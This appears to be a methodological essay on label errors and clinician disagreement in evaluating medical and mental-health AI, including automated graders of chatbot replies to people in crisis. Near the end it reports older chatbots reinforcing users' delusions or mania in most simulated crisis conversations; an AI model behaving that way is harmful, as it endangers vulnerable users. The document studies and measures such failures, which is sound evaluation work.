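The evidence for this recommendation is weak. The researchers counted an answer as correct only if it was A for a patient who left alive or E for one who died. The version of F1 they used equals accuracy when each record gets one answer, so a program that always answered A would have scored 0.50, better than either majority-vote model. Labels can also be learnable without being correct. If a consultant rated every patient C, a model could learn those ratings perfectly, but they would be useless. In one version of a further test, which used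 five hours of readings per patient, models that better reproduced their own consultants' ratings tended to do worse (a correlation of −0.51).

The outside records had fixed outcomes, so the experiment cannot show whether disagreement among consultants would make a good model look poor. Researchers could test this by having all 11 consultants rate a new set of patients, then scoring each model against each consultant's ratings separately. If a model's score varied widely between consultants, the choice of reference label would explain much of its apparent error.

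In *Learning from various labeling strategies for suicide-related messages on social media*, Liu, Homan and colleagues (2017) changed the training labels and the test cases together. Five crowd workers labelled each of 2,000 tweets, and all five agreed on 415. Two experts labelled the other 1,585 and agreed on 1,042. The researchers then trained the same kind of classifier on five combinations of these labels. The highest cross-validation score came from the combination containing only labels on which all five crowd workers or both experts agreed.

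Liu and colleagues conclude that unanimous labels are best for training. But cross-validation tests each classifier on held-back parts of its own dataset, and the unanimous dataset left out the 543 tweets on which the experts disagreed. The classifier trained on it may have scored higher because its training labels were better, because its test tweets were easier, or both. Testing all five classifiers on the same tweets, including the disputed ones, would separate these explanations.

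### Inconsistent coding of violent deaths

Inconsistent labels can also affect official records. In the US National Violent Death Reporting System, trained staff read reports by coroners and police and record whether a crisis, such as a family conflict or an illness, preceded the death. Two people independently check only about 5% of the records. In *Uncovering Misattributed Suicide Causes through Annotation Inconsistency Detection in Death Investigation Notes*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) looked for inconsistent coding in the records of 267,804 suicides between 2003 and 2020.

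They trained classifiers to predict the codes from the reports. For each state, they compared a classifier trained only on other states' records with classifiers also trained on that state's records. The published version, *A natural language processing approach to detect inconsistencies in death investigation notes*, explains that the training sets were the same size, so extra data could not account for any difference. On average, including a state's own records raised F1 by 5.4% on that state's test records and lowered it by 1.1% on other states' records.

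This would be expected if each state's staff had their own coding habits, but it could also happen if the states coded consistently and their coroners and police wrote differently or dealt with different kinds of cases. The pattern was also uneven, since 36 of 43 states had a higher F1 on their own records for physical-health crises, but only about a third did for family and mental-health crises.

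Re-reading individual records gave more direct evidence. Wang and colleagues flagged records when the classifier's prediction repeatedly contradicted the recorded code. For one type of crisis in Ohio, they flagged 159 of 1,077 records. Two raters re-read the flagged records and judged that 89 of the codes were wrong, 87 of them because the original coder had missed a crisis.

After the researchers corrected these codes and retrained the classifier, its F1 rose from 0.691 to 0.733 on other states' records and from 0.679 to 0.714 on Ohio's. They had not corrected the other states' test labels, so the first gain came from better training rather than more accurate test labels. In a separate experiment, they removed the flagged records instead of correcting them. For family crises in Ohio, this raised F1 on other states' records from 0.695 to 0.713, but removing the same number of random records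 raised it to 0.701. About a third of that gain may therefore have been unrelated to finding errors.

The 89 confirmed errors mean that at least 8.3% of the 1,077 codes were wrong. The true figure is unknown because nobody re-read the other 918 records. If 5% of those were also wrong, the overall error rate would be 12.5%.

### Why reviewing only the disagreements is misleading

Developers often respond to a disappointing score by asking experts to recheck the cases where the model disagreed with the label. Suppose a service has 1,000 labelled messages and a model that matches 800 of the labels. The table shows the true position, which the service does not know.

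| | Label right | Label wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 760 | 60 | 820 |
| Model wrong | 140 | 40 | 180 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The model's true accuracy is 82%. Its measured accuracy is 80%, because it matches the 760 correct labels and also 40 wrong ones.

The service asks experts to re-read the 200 disagreements, and they judge every one correctly. They correct 60 wrong labels, which raises the model's score to 86%. This is four points above its true accuracy, because nobody re-reads the 40 messages on which the model and the label are both wrong, and these still count as correct answers.

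When experts review only the cases a model got wrong, and the labels are yes-or-no, the review can never lower the model's score, because each label the experts change turns an error into a correct answer. Even if every original label was right, the experts' occasional mistakes would raise the score.

The corrected labels would also put other models at a disadvantage. Suppose a second model is also right on 82% of messages, but its mistakes are unrelated to the first model's mistakes and to the remaining label errors. It would score about 79% against the corrected labels, seven points below the first model, whose disagreements with the original labels the experts had reviewed.

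Starting with suspicious cases is still an efficient way to find errors. Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Reliable Dermatology Evaluation Benchmarks*, combined an automatic search for problems in six collections of skin images with checks by several dermatologists. But to measure its model's accuracy, a service also needs to check cases that were not marked as suspicious.

### A fairer check

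In the example, the service could have the experts re-read all 200 disagreements and a random 200 of the 800 agreements. If they found wrong labels on 10 of the sampled agreements, or 5%, the service could estimate that 40 of the 800 were wrong. Subtracting these from the 860 apparent successes gives 820, which is the model's true accuracy of 82%. Because the sample is small, the number of wrong labels among the agreements could plausibly be from 22 to 72, and the model's accuracy from 79% to 84%, which still excludes the misleading 86%.

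The experts should not see the original label or the model's answer, as when estimating the error floor. The service should mix the two samples in random order so that the experts don't know why it selected each message. At least two experts who did not supply the original labels should read each message independently, so that the service can also measure how often they disagree.

The sample of cases where the model agreed with the label also shows how often reviewers reject labels that nobody had reason to doubt. If they reject 10% of those labels and 12% of the labels the model disagreed with, incorrect labels are a poor explanation for the model's errors. If the second figure is 50% instead, incorrect labels probably account for many of them.

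*Automated detection of poor-quality data* (Dakka, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) used much of this design. Their software flagged about 200 of 5,856 chest X-rays of children as too unclear to label reliably as pneumonia or normal. A radiologist then read 100 flagged and 100 unflagged X-rays in random order, without seeing the labels or knowing which X-rays were flagged. The radiologist's kappa with the original labels was about 0.05 for the flagged X-rays and 0.65 for the others.

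The software had clearly found images that were hard to read. If the two diagnoses were about equally common in each sample, the radiologist disagreed with roughly 48% of the flagged labels and 18% of the unflagged ones. Across the whole collection, that would mean about 95 disputed labels among the flagged X-rays and about 1,000 among the rest, so a review of only the flagged images would have missed most of the disagreement. With only one radiologist, the study can't show which of the disputed labels were wrong.

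Dakka and colleagues also propose using the software to clean test sets, so that scores better reflect a model's performance. This is risky because the software picks out cases that models repeatedly misclassify, and removing them will tend to raise the score of any similar model even if the labels were right. Some of the researchers worked for Presagen, an AI company, and the method had already helped produce a commercial system for assessing embryos.

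Using a language model to settle disagreements creates a similar problem. For a new Turkish dataset, Dzafic and colleagues had two raters sort posts into four categories. When the raters chose different categories but agreed on whether a post was suicidal, the researchers used whichever rater's label ChatGPT or Gemini matched, which settled 1,925 posts. A language model related to ChatGPT or Gemini might score well on those four categories partly because it tends to classify posts the same way they do.

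A blind review can have several outcomes, which call for different responses.

| What the reviewers find | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| They reject many labels among the disagreements but few among the agreements | Label errors are lowering the model's score |
| They confirm most labels in both samples | The model is responsible for most of its errors |
| They reject many labels in both samples | The model has learned the original raters' mistakes, or the reviewers are using a different standard |
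| They often disagree with one another | The messages are ambiguous, or the reviewers have different thresholds |
| They change their minds after reading more of the person's history | The original raters and the model lacked information |

The service should then repeat the calculation for different groups of people and types of message. Overall accuracy could be 82% even if both the raters and the model tend to miss distress in one group, such as people who write indirectly or in a second language. Each group needs its own random sample of cases where the raters and the model agree, because the mistakes they share occur only in those cases.

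The effect of label errors is hard to measure in small groups. Wang and colleagues compared how often the Colorado records listed a mental-health crisis for women and for men. The odds ratio was 0.20 (95% interval 0.03 to 1.42) and rose to 0.48 after they removed the records with flagged errors. Those errors may have distorted the comparison, but the estimate was too uncertain to tell.

### Label errors as an untested explanation

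Researchers sometimes attribute a model's errors to its labels without measuring how good the labels are. In *Performance and safety of a fine-tuned small language model*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested a model that sorted children arriving at a Korean emergency department into five levels of urgency. The reference label was the level a triage nurse had chosen, and the model matched it for 58.6% of 14,832 visits.

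Lee and colleagues suggest that label noise may have limited this score, and that some of the model's errors may have been borderline cases. This is plausible, since earlier studies found that nurses don't always agree on the middle levels of the scale. But the researchers had no data on agreement between nurses at this hospital, and they recommend that future studies collect it.

The paper's own results show that the nurses' inconsistency cannot explain all of the language model's errors. A simpler model that used only structured data, such as vital signs, matched the same nurses' labels for 69.4% of visits. The language model received the structured data as well as the nurses' notes, so its lowest achievable error rate could not have been much above 30.6%. Its error rate was 41.4%, so at least a quarter of its errors were avoidable.

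The training method probably explains some of those errors. Lee and colleagues penalised the model more for underestimating urgency than for overestimating it. The model rated 26.6% of visits as more urgent than the nurse had, compared with 14.5% for the simpler model. It made fewer of the most dangerous kinds of error overall but recognised only 38% of the most urgent cases. The researchers say that label noise does not make such misses less important.

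The hospital could measure the noise by having a second nurse independently assess a random sample of the same children. If the two nurses agreed on 80% of children, their disagreement could account for at most 20 of the model's 41.4 points of error. The rest would come from the model or from information only the nurses had, such as how a child looked or breathed.

### What STARD-AI asks researchers to report

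Readers can judge such explanations only if researchers describe how they produced the labels. Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues (2025) consulted more than 240 people for *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, which adds 18 new or modified items to an existing checklist of what studies of diagnostic tests should report.

*The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* has several items that bear on disputed labels. It asks researchers to report:

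- who labelled the data, their experience and background, and whether they did so during care or afterwards
- what the reference label was, why the researchers chose it and where they set any cut-offs
- whether the people who assigned the reference labels could see the model's results or other clinical information
- how the researchers handled unclear or missing results
- a table of the model's answers against the reference labels, with margins of error for the accuracy figures
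- any analysis of the model's errors, of variation in its accuracy or of its fairness to different groups

These details would let readers spot several of the problems described above, such as a team dropping its disputed cases or letting raters see the model's answers. However, the checklist has researchers report error and fairness analyses only if they carried them out, and that entry is blank in one completed copy.

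No item on the checklist explicitly covers how often the raters agreed, so researchers could complete all of it without giving readers enough information to estimate a ceiling. To make that estimate possible, they would also need to publish each rater's label for every case or, if privacy rules prevent this, a table of how often each pair of raters chose each combination of labels.

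## Clinicians rating chatbot replies to people in crisis

When clinicians test a chatbot, they often label its reply instead of the person's risk. Suppose someone writes to a chatbot, "I'm so tired of being a problem for everybody." The chatbot answers warmly and suggests calling a friend, but doesn't ask about suicidal thoughts. One clinician marks the reply as unsafe because of that omission. Another accepts it because it is kind and encourages the writer to contact someone. The two clinicians could disagree about the reply even if they agreed about the writer's risk.

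Developers need to check far more chatbot replies than clinicians can read, so they use language models as automated graders that apply written criteria to the replies. They train or test these graders with clinicians' ratings. Disagreement between clinicians therefore limits how closely a grader can match them. It does not limit the chatbot's own score in the same way, because the chatbot's task is not to predict anyone's label.

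### OpenAI's 91% score

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes an update to GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model. More than 170 clinicians wrote ideal answers, gave advice or rated replies. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies to conversations about suicide and self-harm, psychosis and mania, or emotional reliance on the chatbot. They agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. OpenAI does not give a separate rate for suicide.

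OpenAI also ran an automated test on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. The updated model complied with the company's desired behaviour in 91% of cases, up from 77% for the previous version. The 91% is how often an automated grader approved of a reply, whereas the clinicians' 77% is how often two of them gave the same verdict, so comparing the two doesn't show that the model exceeded a human ceiling.

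The two figures could not describe the same set of ratings. If two clinicians disagree on 25% of replies, each disputed reply gets one approval and one rejection, so their average approval rate can't exceed 87.5%. To average 91% approval, they would have to agree on at least 82% of replies.

Clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time, so the earlier formulas imply that the best possible grader would match a randomly chosen clinician on somewhere between 71% and 87% of replies. OpenAI does not say how often its grader matched the clinicians.

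A companion document, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), reports scores of 93.3% and 89.0% in two self-harm categories. These appear to come from separate tests, in which graders checked only whether replies contained anything OpenAI's policies forbid, so an unhelpful reply could pass. OpenAI built the tests around cases its earlier models had handled poorly, so the error rates do not represent ordinary use.

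The clinicians' direct comparison of models is more informative. On 630 replies about suicide and self-harm, they found 52% fewer undesirable answers from the updated model than from the older GPT-4o. Random rating errors would make such an improvement look smaller than it was. For example, if the true rate of bad replies fell from 40% to 10%, a 75% reduction, and clinicians misjudged 15% of replies at random, the measured rate would fall from 43% to 22%, a 49% reduction. A shared preference for the newer model's style could make the improvement look larger than it was.

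OpenAI has since released a broader test, MentalHealthBench, which more than 80 licensed experts helped develop (OpenAI, *Introducing MentalHealthBench*, 2026). It covers everyday difficulties as well as emergencies, so the 2025 agreement rates may not apply to it.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

The three psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues agreed much less. Each rated 360 replies from four chatbots on eight five-point scales, without knowing which chatbot had written them. The ICC for a single rater ranged from 0.087 for boundaries and disclaimers to 0.295 for active listening. All eight values are below the conventional minimum of 0.40.

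The ICCs are low partly because the replies were similar, and an ICC falls when cases differ little. On the two harm scales, each psychiatrist's average rating was between 3.9 and 4.8 out of 5, where 5 means no harm.

According to the paper's abstract, the psychiatrists disagreed most about replies on suicide and self-harm. In the detailed results, however, disagreement was marginally higher for hallucinations, with an average deviation of 0.602 points, compared with 0.598 for suicidal thoughts and 0.566 for self-harm. It was lowest for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, at 0.461. The difference between that and suicidal thoughts is statistically significant but only 0.14 points on a five-point scale.

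Interviews with the psychiatrists linked many of the differences to their clinical priorities, described in the first section. The clearest example is the boundaries scale, on which rater C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies, including 163 of the 170 that rater A had given a 4. Rater C said that a high rating required the chatbot to remind the user that it was an AI and not a professional. Rater A was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy.

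Krippendorff's alpha for this scale was −0.203, which Jafari and colleagues interpret to mean that when one psychiatrist's rating was high, the others' were low. But a constant gap between raters can also make alpha negative, and the slightly positive ICC suggests that the psychiatrists did not rank the replies in opposite orders.

Jafari and colleagues may have misread rater C's harm ratings. Rater C gave the lowest ratings for empathy and boundaries but the highest on both harm scales. They took the high harm ratings as a sign that C saw the most danger, which would fit a consistently strict approach. But the written scale gives a 5 to replies with "no foreseeable harm", so if C followed it, C saw the least danger. In that case, C may have thought the replies were safe but poor.

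### Higher agreement with a more detailed form

In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) found much closer agreement. They tested VERA-MH, an automated evaluation of how chatbots respond to suicide risk, on 90 conversations between chatbots and simulated users. Three clinicians rated each conversation on five dimensions, such as whether the chatbot checked for suicidal thoughts and whether it guided the user to human help. The possible ratings were "best practice", "suboptimal", "high potential for harm" and "not relevant".

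Alpha was 0.77 among the clinicians (95% interval 0.71 to 0.82) and 0.81 between a grader based on GPT-4o and the clinicians' consensus (0.75 to 0.87). The higher figure doesn't show that the grader outperformed the clinicians, because a consensus label is easier to match than an individual clinician's ratings. When the researchers treated the grader as a fourth rater, alpha for the group was 0.76, almost the same as for the clinicians alone.

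The published counts cover 1,350 clinician ratings, three for each of 450 items. The clinicians were unanimous on 336 items, split two to one on 113 and all chose different ratings on one. A grader giving one rating per item could therefore match at most 1,235 of the individual ratings, or 91.5%. The GPT-4o grader matched 82.8%, almost nine points below that ceiling but about as often as clinicians matched each other, since pairs of clinicians agreed 83.0% of the time.

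Clinicians' ratings were not unanimous on 25% of items, which Bentley and colleagues describe as clinicians disagreeing 25% of the time. The disagreement rate between two clinicians was 17%. The most common disagreement, at 27.5% of the total, was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm". A single item on the rating form could move a conversation from one rating to the other.

Four graders based on different language models also missed 15% to 23% of the cases that the clinicians' consensus had marked as having high potential for harm, which the overall agreement figures obscured. Each grader's ratings were consistent across five runs, with alphas of 0.92 to 0.98, so rerunning the same grader would not catch most of these misses.

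Graders can also differ in the direction of their errors. The GPT-4o grader was harsher than the clinicians' consensus as often as it was more lenient. But *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2026), which compares four automated graders with human experts over 70,000 ratings, reports that the graders systematically gave higher scores than the experts. The graders were reliable on guidance and informativeness, less precise on empathy and partly unreliable on safety.

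### Why the two studies differ

| | Psychiatrists' study | VERA-MH study |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | Three psychiatrists chosen for their different backgrounds | Six psychologists, counsellors and therapists from one company |
| Preparation | One 90-minute session | Training and practice, then feedback after each set of 30 conversations |
| What they rated | One reply at a time | A conversation of up to 20 turns |
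| Rating form | Eight broad five-point scales | 30 specific items, converted into categories by fixed rules |
| Main statistic | ICC, 0.087 to 0.295 | Alpha, 0.77 |

The choice of statistic explains little of the gap, because Jafari and colleagues also calculated alpha, and it was only 0.147 for all eight scales together.

The VERA-MH conversations varied more, however, which gave the clinicians more real differences to agree on. They rated 31% of items as best practice, 34% as suboptimal and 24% as potentially very harmful. They also saw whole conversations, so they had to imagine less about the user. One of Jafari's psychiatrists pointed out that two raters might picture different people receiving the same reply.

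The choice of raters probably mattered too. Jafari and colleagues looked for psychiatrists with different approaches, while all the VERA-MH raters worked for Spring Health, the mental health company that developed the test. Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that a shared workplace culture may have raised agreement and clinicians elsewhere might agree less without the same training.

The rating forms also differed on whether a chatbot should remind the user that it is an AI, the question that divided raters A and C. Under the VERA-MH rules, a chatbot that fails to do so gets a "suboptimal" rating, even if the clinician considers the reminder unnecessary. Because the studies differed in so many other ways, they can't show how much of the gap came from the rating forms.

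### Whether better instructions can remove the disagreement

Jafari and colleagues doubt that more training or discussion would help. The psychiatrists had already practised together, and longer discussion might produce conformity instead of independent judgement. They also argue that settling a disagreement by discussion assumes there is a correct answer, and one psychiatrist told them that there is no objective test for a good response.

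The best evidence for the opposite view comes from clinicians who answered different kinds of questions about the same conversations. In *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), three clinicians checked chatbot replies against specific criteria, such as whether the reply named a particular crisis line. They agreed on 83.4% of 2,908 criteria, with a kappa of 0.64. But kappa was only about 0.03 when they rated the safety of each chatbot turn on a three-point scale, and about 0.05 when they judged whether each turn was fit to send.

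That is a large difference for the same three people. Some of it may come from imbalanced ratings, if the clinicians considered nearly every turn safe. Even so, Rein and colleagues judged the turn ratings too unreliable to use.

Clinicians still disagreed when they had specific criteria. They agreed least, at 75.1%, on whether a reply had recognised the user's distress. Rein and colleagues tested whether this was because the distress was subtle or the criteria were vague. Agreement was slightly lower when users stated their distress openly, so subtlety was not the cause. Vagueness did not seem to be the cause either, since quoting the user's own words in the criterion made no difference.

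Rein and colleagues attribute the disagreement to a gap in the rating instructions rather than to irreducible clinical subjectivity. Some clinicians may have wanted the reply to name the distress, while others accepted a reply that acted on it without naming it. The researchers reached this explanation by ruling out others and have not yet tested it with new instructions.

The dispute over boundaries was also about whether a chatbot must say something outright or can show it. The study's written scale was unclear too. It defined a 2 as "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans" and a 4 as a clear statement of the chatbot's role with a recommendation of professional care. A reply that had no disclaimer but did not overstep fits neither description. If few replies contained a disclaimer, as rater C recalled, C's low ratings may reflect a literal reading of the scale as much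 as a clinical philosophy.

The psychiatrists may have had real differences of principle. But they rated each reply only once, so Jafari and colleagues can't separate firm convictions from ordinary inconsistency. The interviews also came after the ratings, so a psychiatrist might have given a principled reason for what had been a quick impression. The evidence for a systematic difference is strong for the boundaries scale and weaker for the others.

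A fairer test would randomly assign clinicians with different approaches to rate the same replies using either broad scales or specific items, then have them rate some of the replies again weeks later. If the specific items produced close agreement, researchers would still need to find out whether the clinicians thought the rules were right or were just following them.

### What each view implies for the error floor

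If the disagreement is principled, a grader that predicts a randomly chosen clinician's rating has a minimum error rate that better training cannot reduce. That minimum can be much lower if the grader is given the rater's identity. On the boundaries scale, a program that always answered "2" would match rater C on 332 replies (92%). Rater A's ratings were spread across 3, 4 and 5. If A gave none of those 332 replies a 2, any single answer would differ from at least one of the three psychiatrists' ratings on each of them, and no program's average agreement with the three could exceed 69%.

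Averaging can still produce a stable score. The ICC for all eight scales together was 0.27 for one psychiatrist and 0.53 for the average of three. By the same formula, the average of 11 psychiatrists would reach 0.80, although the boundaries scale would need 42. This assumes that additional psychiatrists would vary in the same way as the first three. The claim that principled disagreement "cannot be averaged away" is therefore wrong if it means that the average will never stabilize. The stronger objection is that a service might adopt the average as its policy without anyone having decided that it was good care. On boundaries, the three psychiatrists averaged 3.8, 3.5 and 2.1, and the combined average of 3.2 does not show that one of them gave much lower ratings than the other two.

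If raters disagree because the instructions are unclear, a better rubric raises the ceiling on accuracy. Raters could easily apply a rule that every reply must include a reminder that the chatbot is an AI, or a rule that no reminder is necessary. Either rule could bring the ceiling close to 100%, because the rubric's writers would have settled the question before rating began, but the same chatbot might pass under one rule and fail under the other.

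Both views can be partly right. A service that needs a consistent policy has good reason to write specific rules, and experience with DistressBench suggests that such rules can remove much of the disagreement in the labels. The service should then say who chose the rules and which reasonable clinicians would object to them, because those objections will no longer show up as disagreement in the labels.

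### Alternatives to one consensus score

Jafari and colleagues recommend measuring agreement separately for each quality of a reply before deciding how to combine ratings. For example, a team could use a consensus label for whether a reply includes a working crisis number, but keep each clinician's rating of how directive the reply should be.

They also suggest asking clinicians to state their clinical approach before they start rating. The team could then report a chatbot's score under each approach, which would have shown immediately that rater C wanted explicit disclaimers. A crisis line with a clear policy could give more weight to clinicians who share it. This is harder for a general-purpose chatbot, because it may be unclear whether the next user is curious about coping strategies or in immediate danger.

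A developer could also treat clinicians' disagreement about a type of reply as a warning, and have the chatbot respond more cautiously or pass the conversation to a person. However, Jafari and colleagues warn that ending a supportive conversation too readily could harm people who have little access to professional care.

### When most replies get the same verdict

The DistressBench results show how low kappa can be when nearly all replies get the same verdict.

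| What the criterion checks | Share of criteria met | Agreement between clinicians | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives suitable crisis resources | 64% | 89.5% | 0.77 |
| Offers steps to reduce distress | 45% | 80.9% | 0.61 |
| Recognises the distress | 75% | 75.1% | 0.33 |
| Includes a disclaimer | 5% | 92.8% | 0.27 |
| Avoids moralising | 90% | 85.9% | 0.21 |

Clinicians agreed most often about disclaimers, mainly by agreeing that a reply had none. The kappa for disclaimers is among the lowest, so Rein and colleagues prefer AC1, which is 0.92 for disclaimers. That figure may overstate how well clinicians agree on which replies contain a disclaimer. If each clinician found a disclaimer about 5% of the time, the published agreement rate implies that when one clinician found a disclaimer, a second did too only about three times in ten.

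MHSafeEval, another safety test for mental health chatbots, shows the same pattern, with agreement of 78% to 87% but kappas of 0.33 to 0.39. These figures imply chance agreement of roughly 64% to 81%. By contrast, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues report in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* that an automated grader matched the majority of experts in 83.3% of cases with a kappa of 0.667, which implies chance agreement of 50%. Their test covers many effects of AI besides crisis support.

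### What DistressBench and Transluce can support

DistressBench uses a panel of three automated graders to score 25 chatbots on 718 conversations written by clinicians. The panel's kappa was 0.73 with individual clinicians and 0.82 with the clinicians' majority, while the kappa between clinicians was 0.64. As earlier sections explained, higher agreement does not make the panel more expert than the clinicians, and Rein and colleagues do not claim that it does. They picked the best of 455 possible panels, but its kappa with individual clinicians was still about 0.72 or 0.73 in tests on conversations left out of the selection.

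The best chatbot met 88.4% of the criteria, weighted by importance, and the median chatbot met 71.4%. A second panel, which shared no graders with the first, scored the chatbots 4.5 points lower on average but ranked them almost identically. The results are therefore better evidence of large differences between chatbots than of any chatbot's exact score. Rein and colleagues found that only 11 of the 24 gaps between neighbouring chatbots in the ranking were statistically reliable.

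Replies that clinicians had edited scored 98.7%, which shows that a reply can meet nearly all the criteria at once. The score is not a ceiling on human performance, because the clinicians, unlike the chatbots, could see the criteria.

Rein and colleagues found that chatbots often recognise a crisis but leave out a recommended resource. This happened in 35.3% of the conversations in which a chatbot met every criterion for recognising the crisis. On the sample that clinicians checked, the rate was 38.0% using their labels and 38.6% using the automated panel's, so the automated grading did not create the pattern. In a review of 200 of these conversations, 94.5% still offered some route to a person who could help. The scores were also only weakly linked to clinicians' overall judgements, so a score of 88.4% does not mean that 88.4% of replies were good care.

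In August 2026, Transluce, an independent evaluator of AI systems, published a larger study of 77 model variants. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations with users in crisis and used automated graders to check them for 14 behaviours that more than 30 clinical experts had helped define. Transluce lists human labelling among its checks on the graders and refers readers to its full report for details. Readers would need an agreement figure for each behaviour to judge how precise its measured rate is, because the numbers of experts and conversations do not show how often the experts agreed.

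Some differences between models are too large for random grading errors to explain. Three older models reinforced delusions or mania in 69% to 82% of the simulated conversations, compared with about 2% to 36% for the newest models. Random errors would shrink such a gap, so the graders could have exaggerated it only if they treated the older and newer models' replies differently, for example because of the replies' style.

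Smaller differences should be interpreted more carefully, especially for behaviours on which clinicians might disagree. Transluce describes a grey area in which a chatbot helps with creative writing that may be about the user's own suicide. Clinicians could disagree about when a story counts as a warning sign, and the rate a grader measures would depend on how its instructions defined one.

Transluce also found almost no cases in which the newer models encouraged or assisted suicide. A rate close to zero means the graders raised few false alarms, but they could still have missed cases, as the VERA-MH graders did. Transluce has released the transcripts, so clinicians could estimate how many cases the graders missed by reading a random sample of the conversations they passed.
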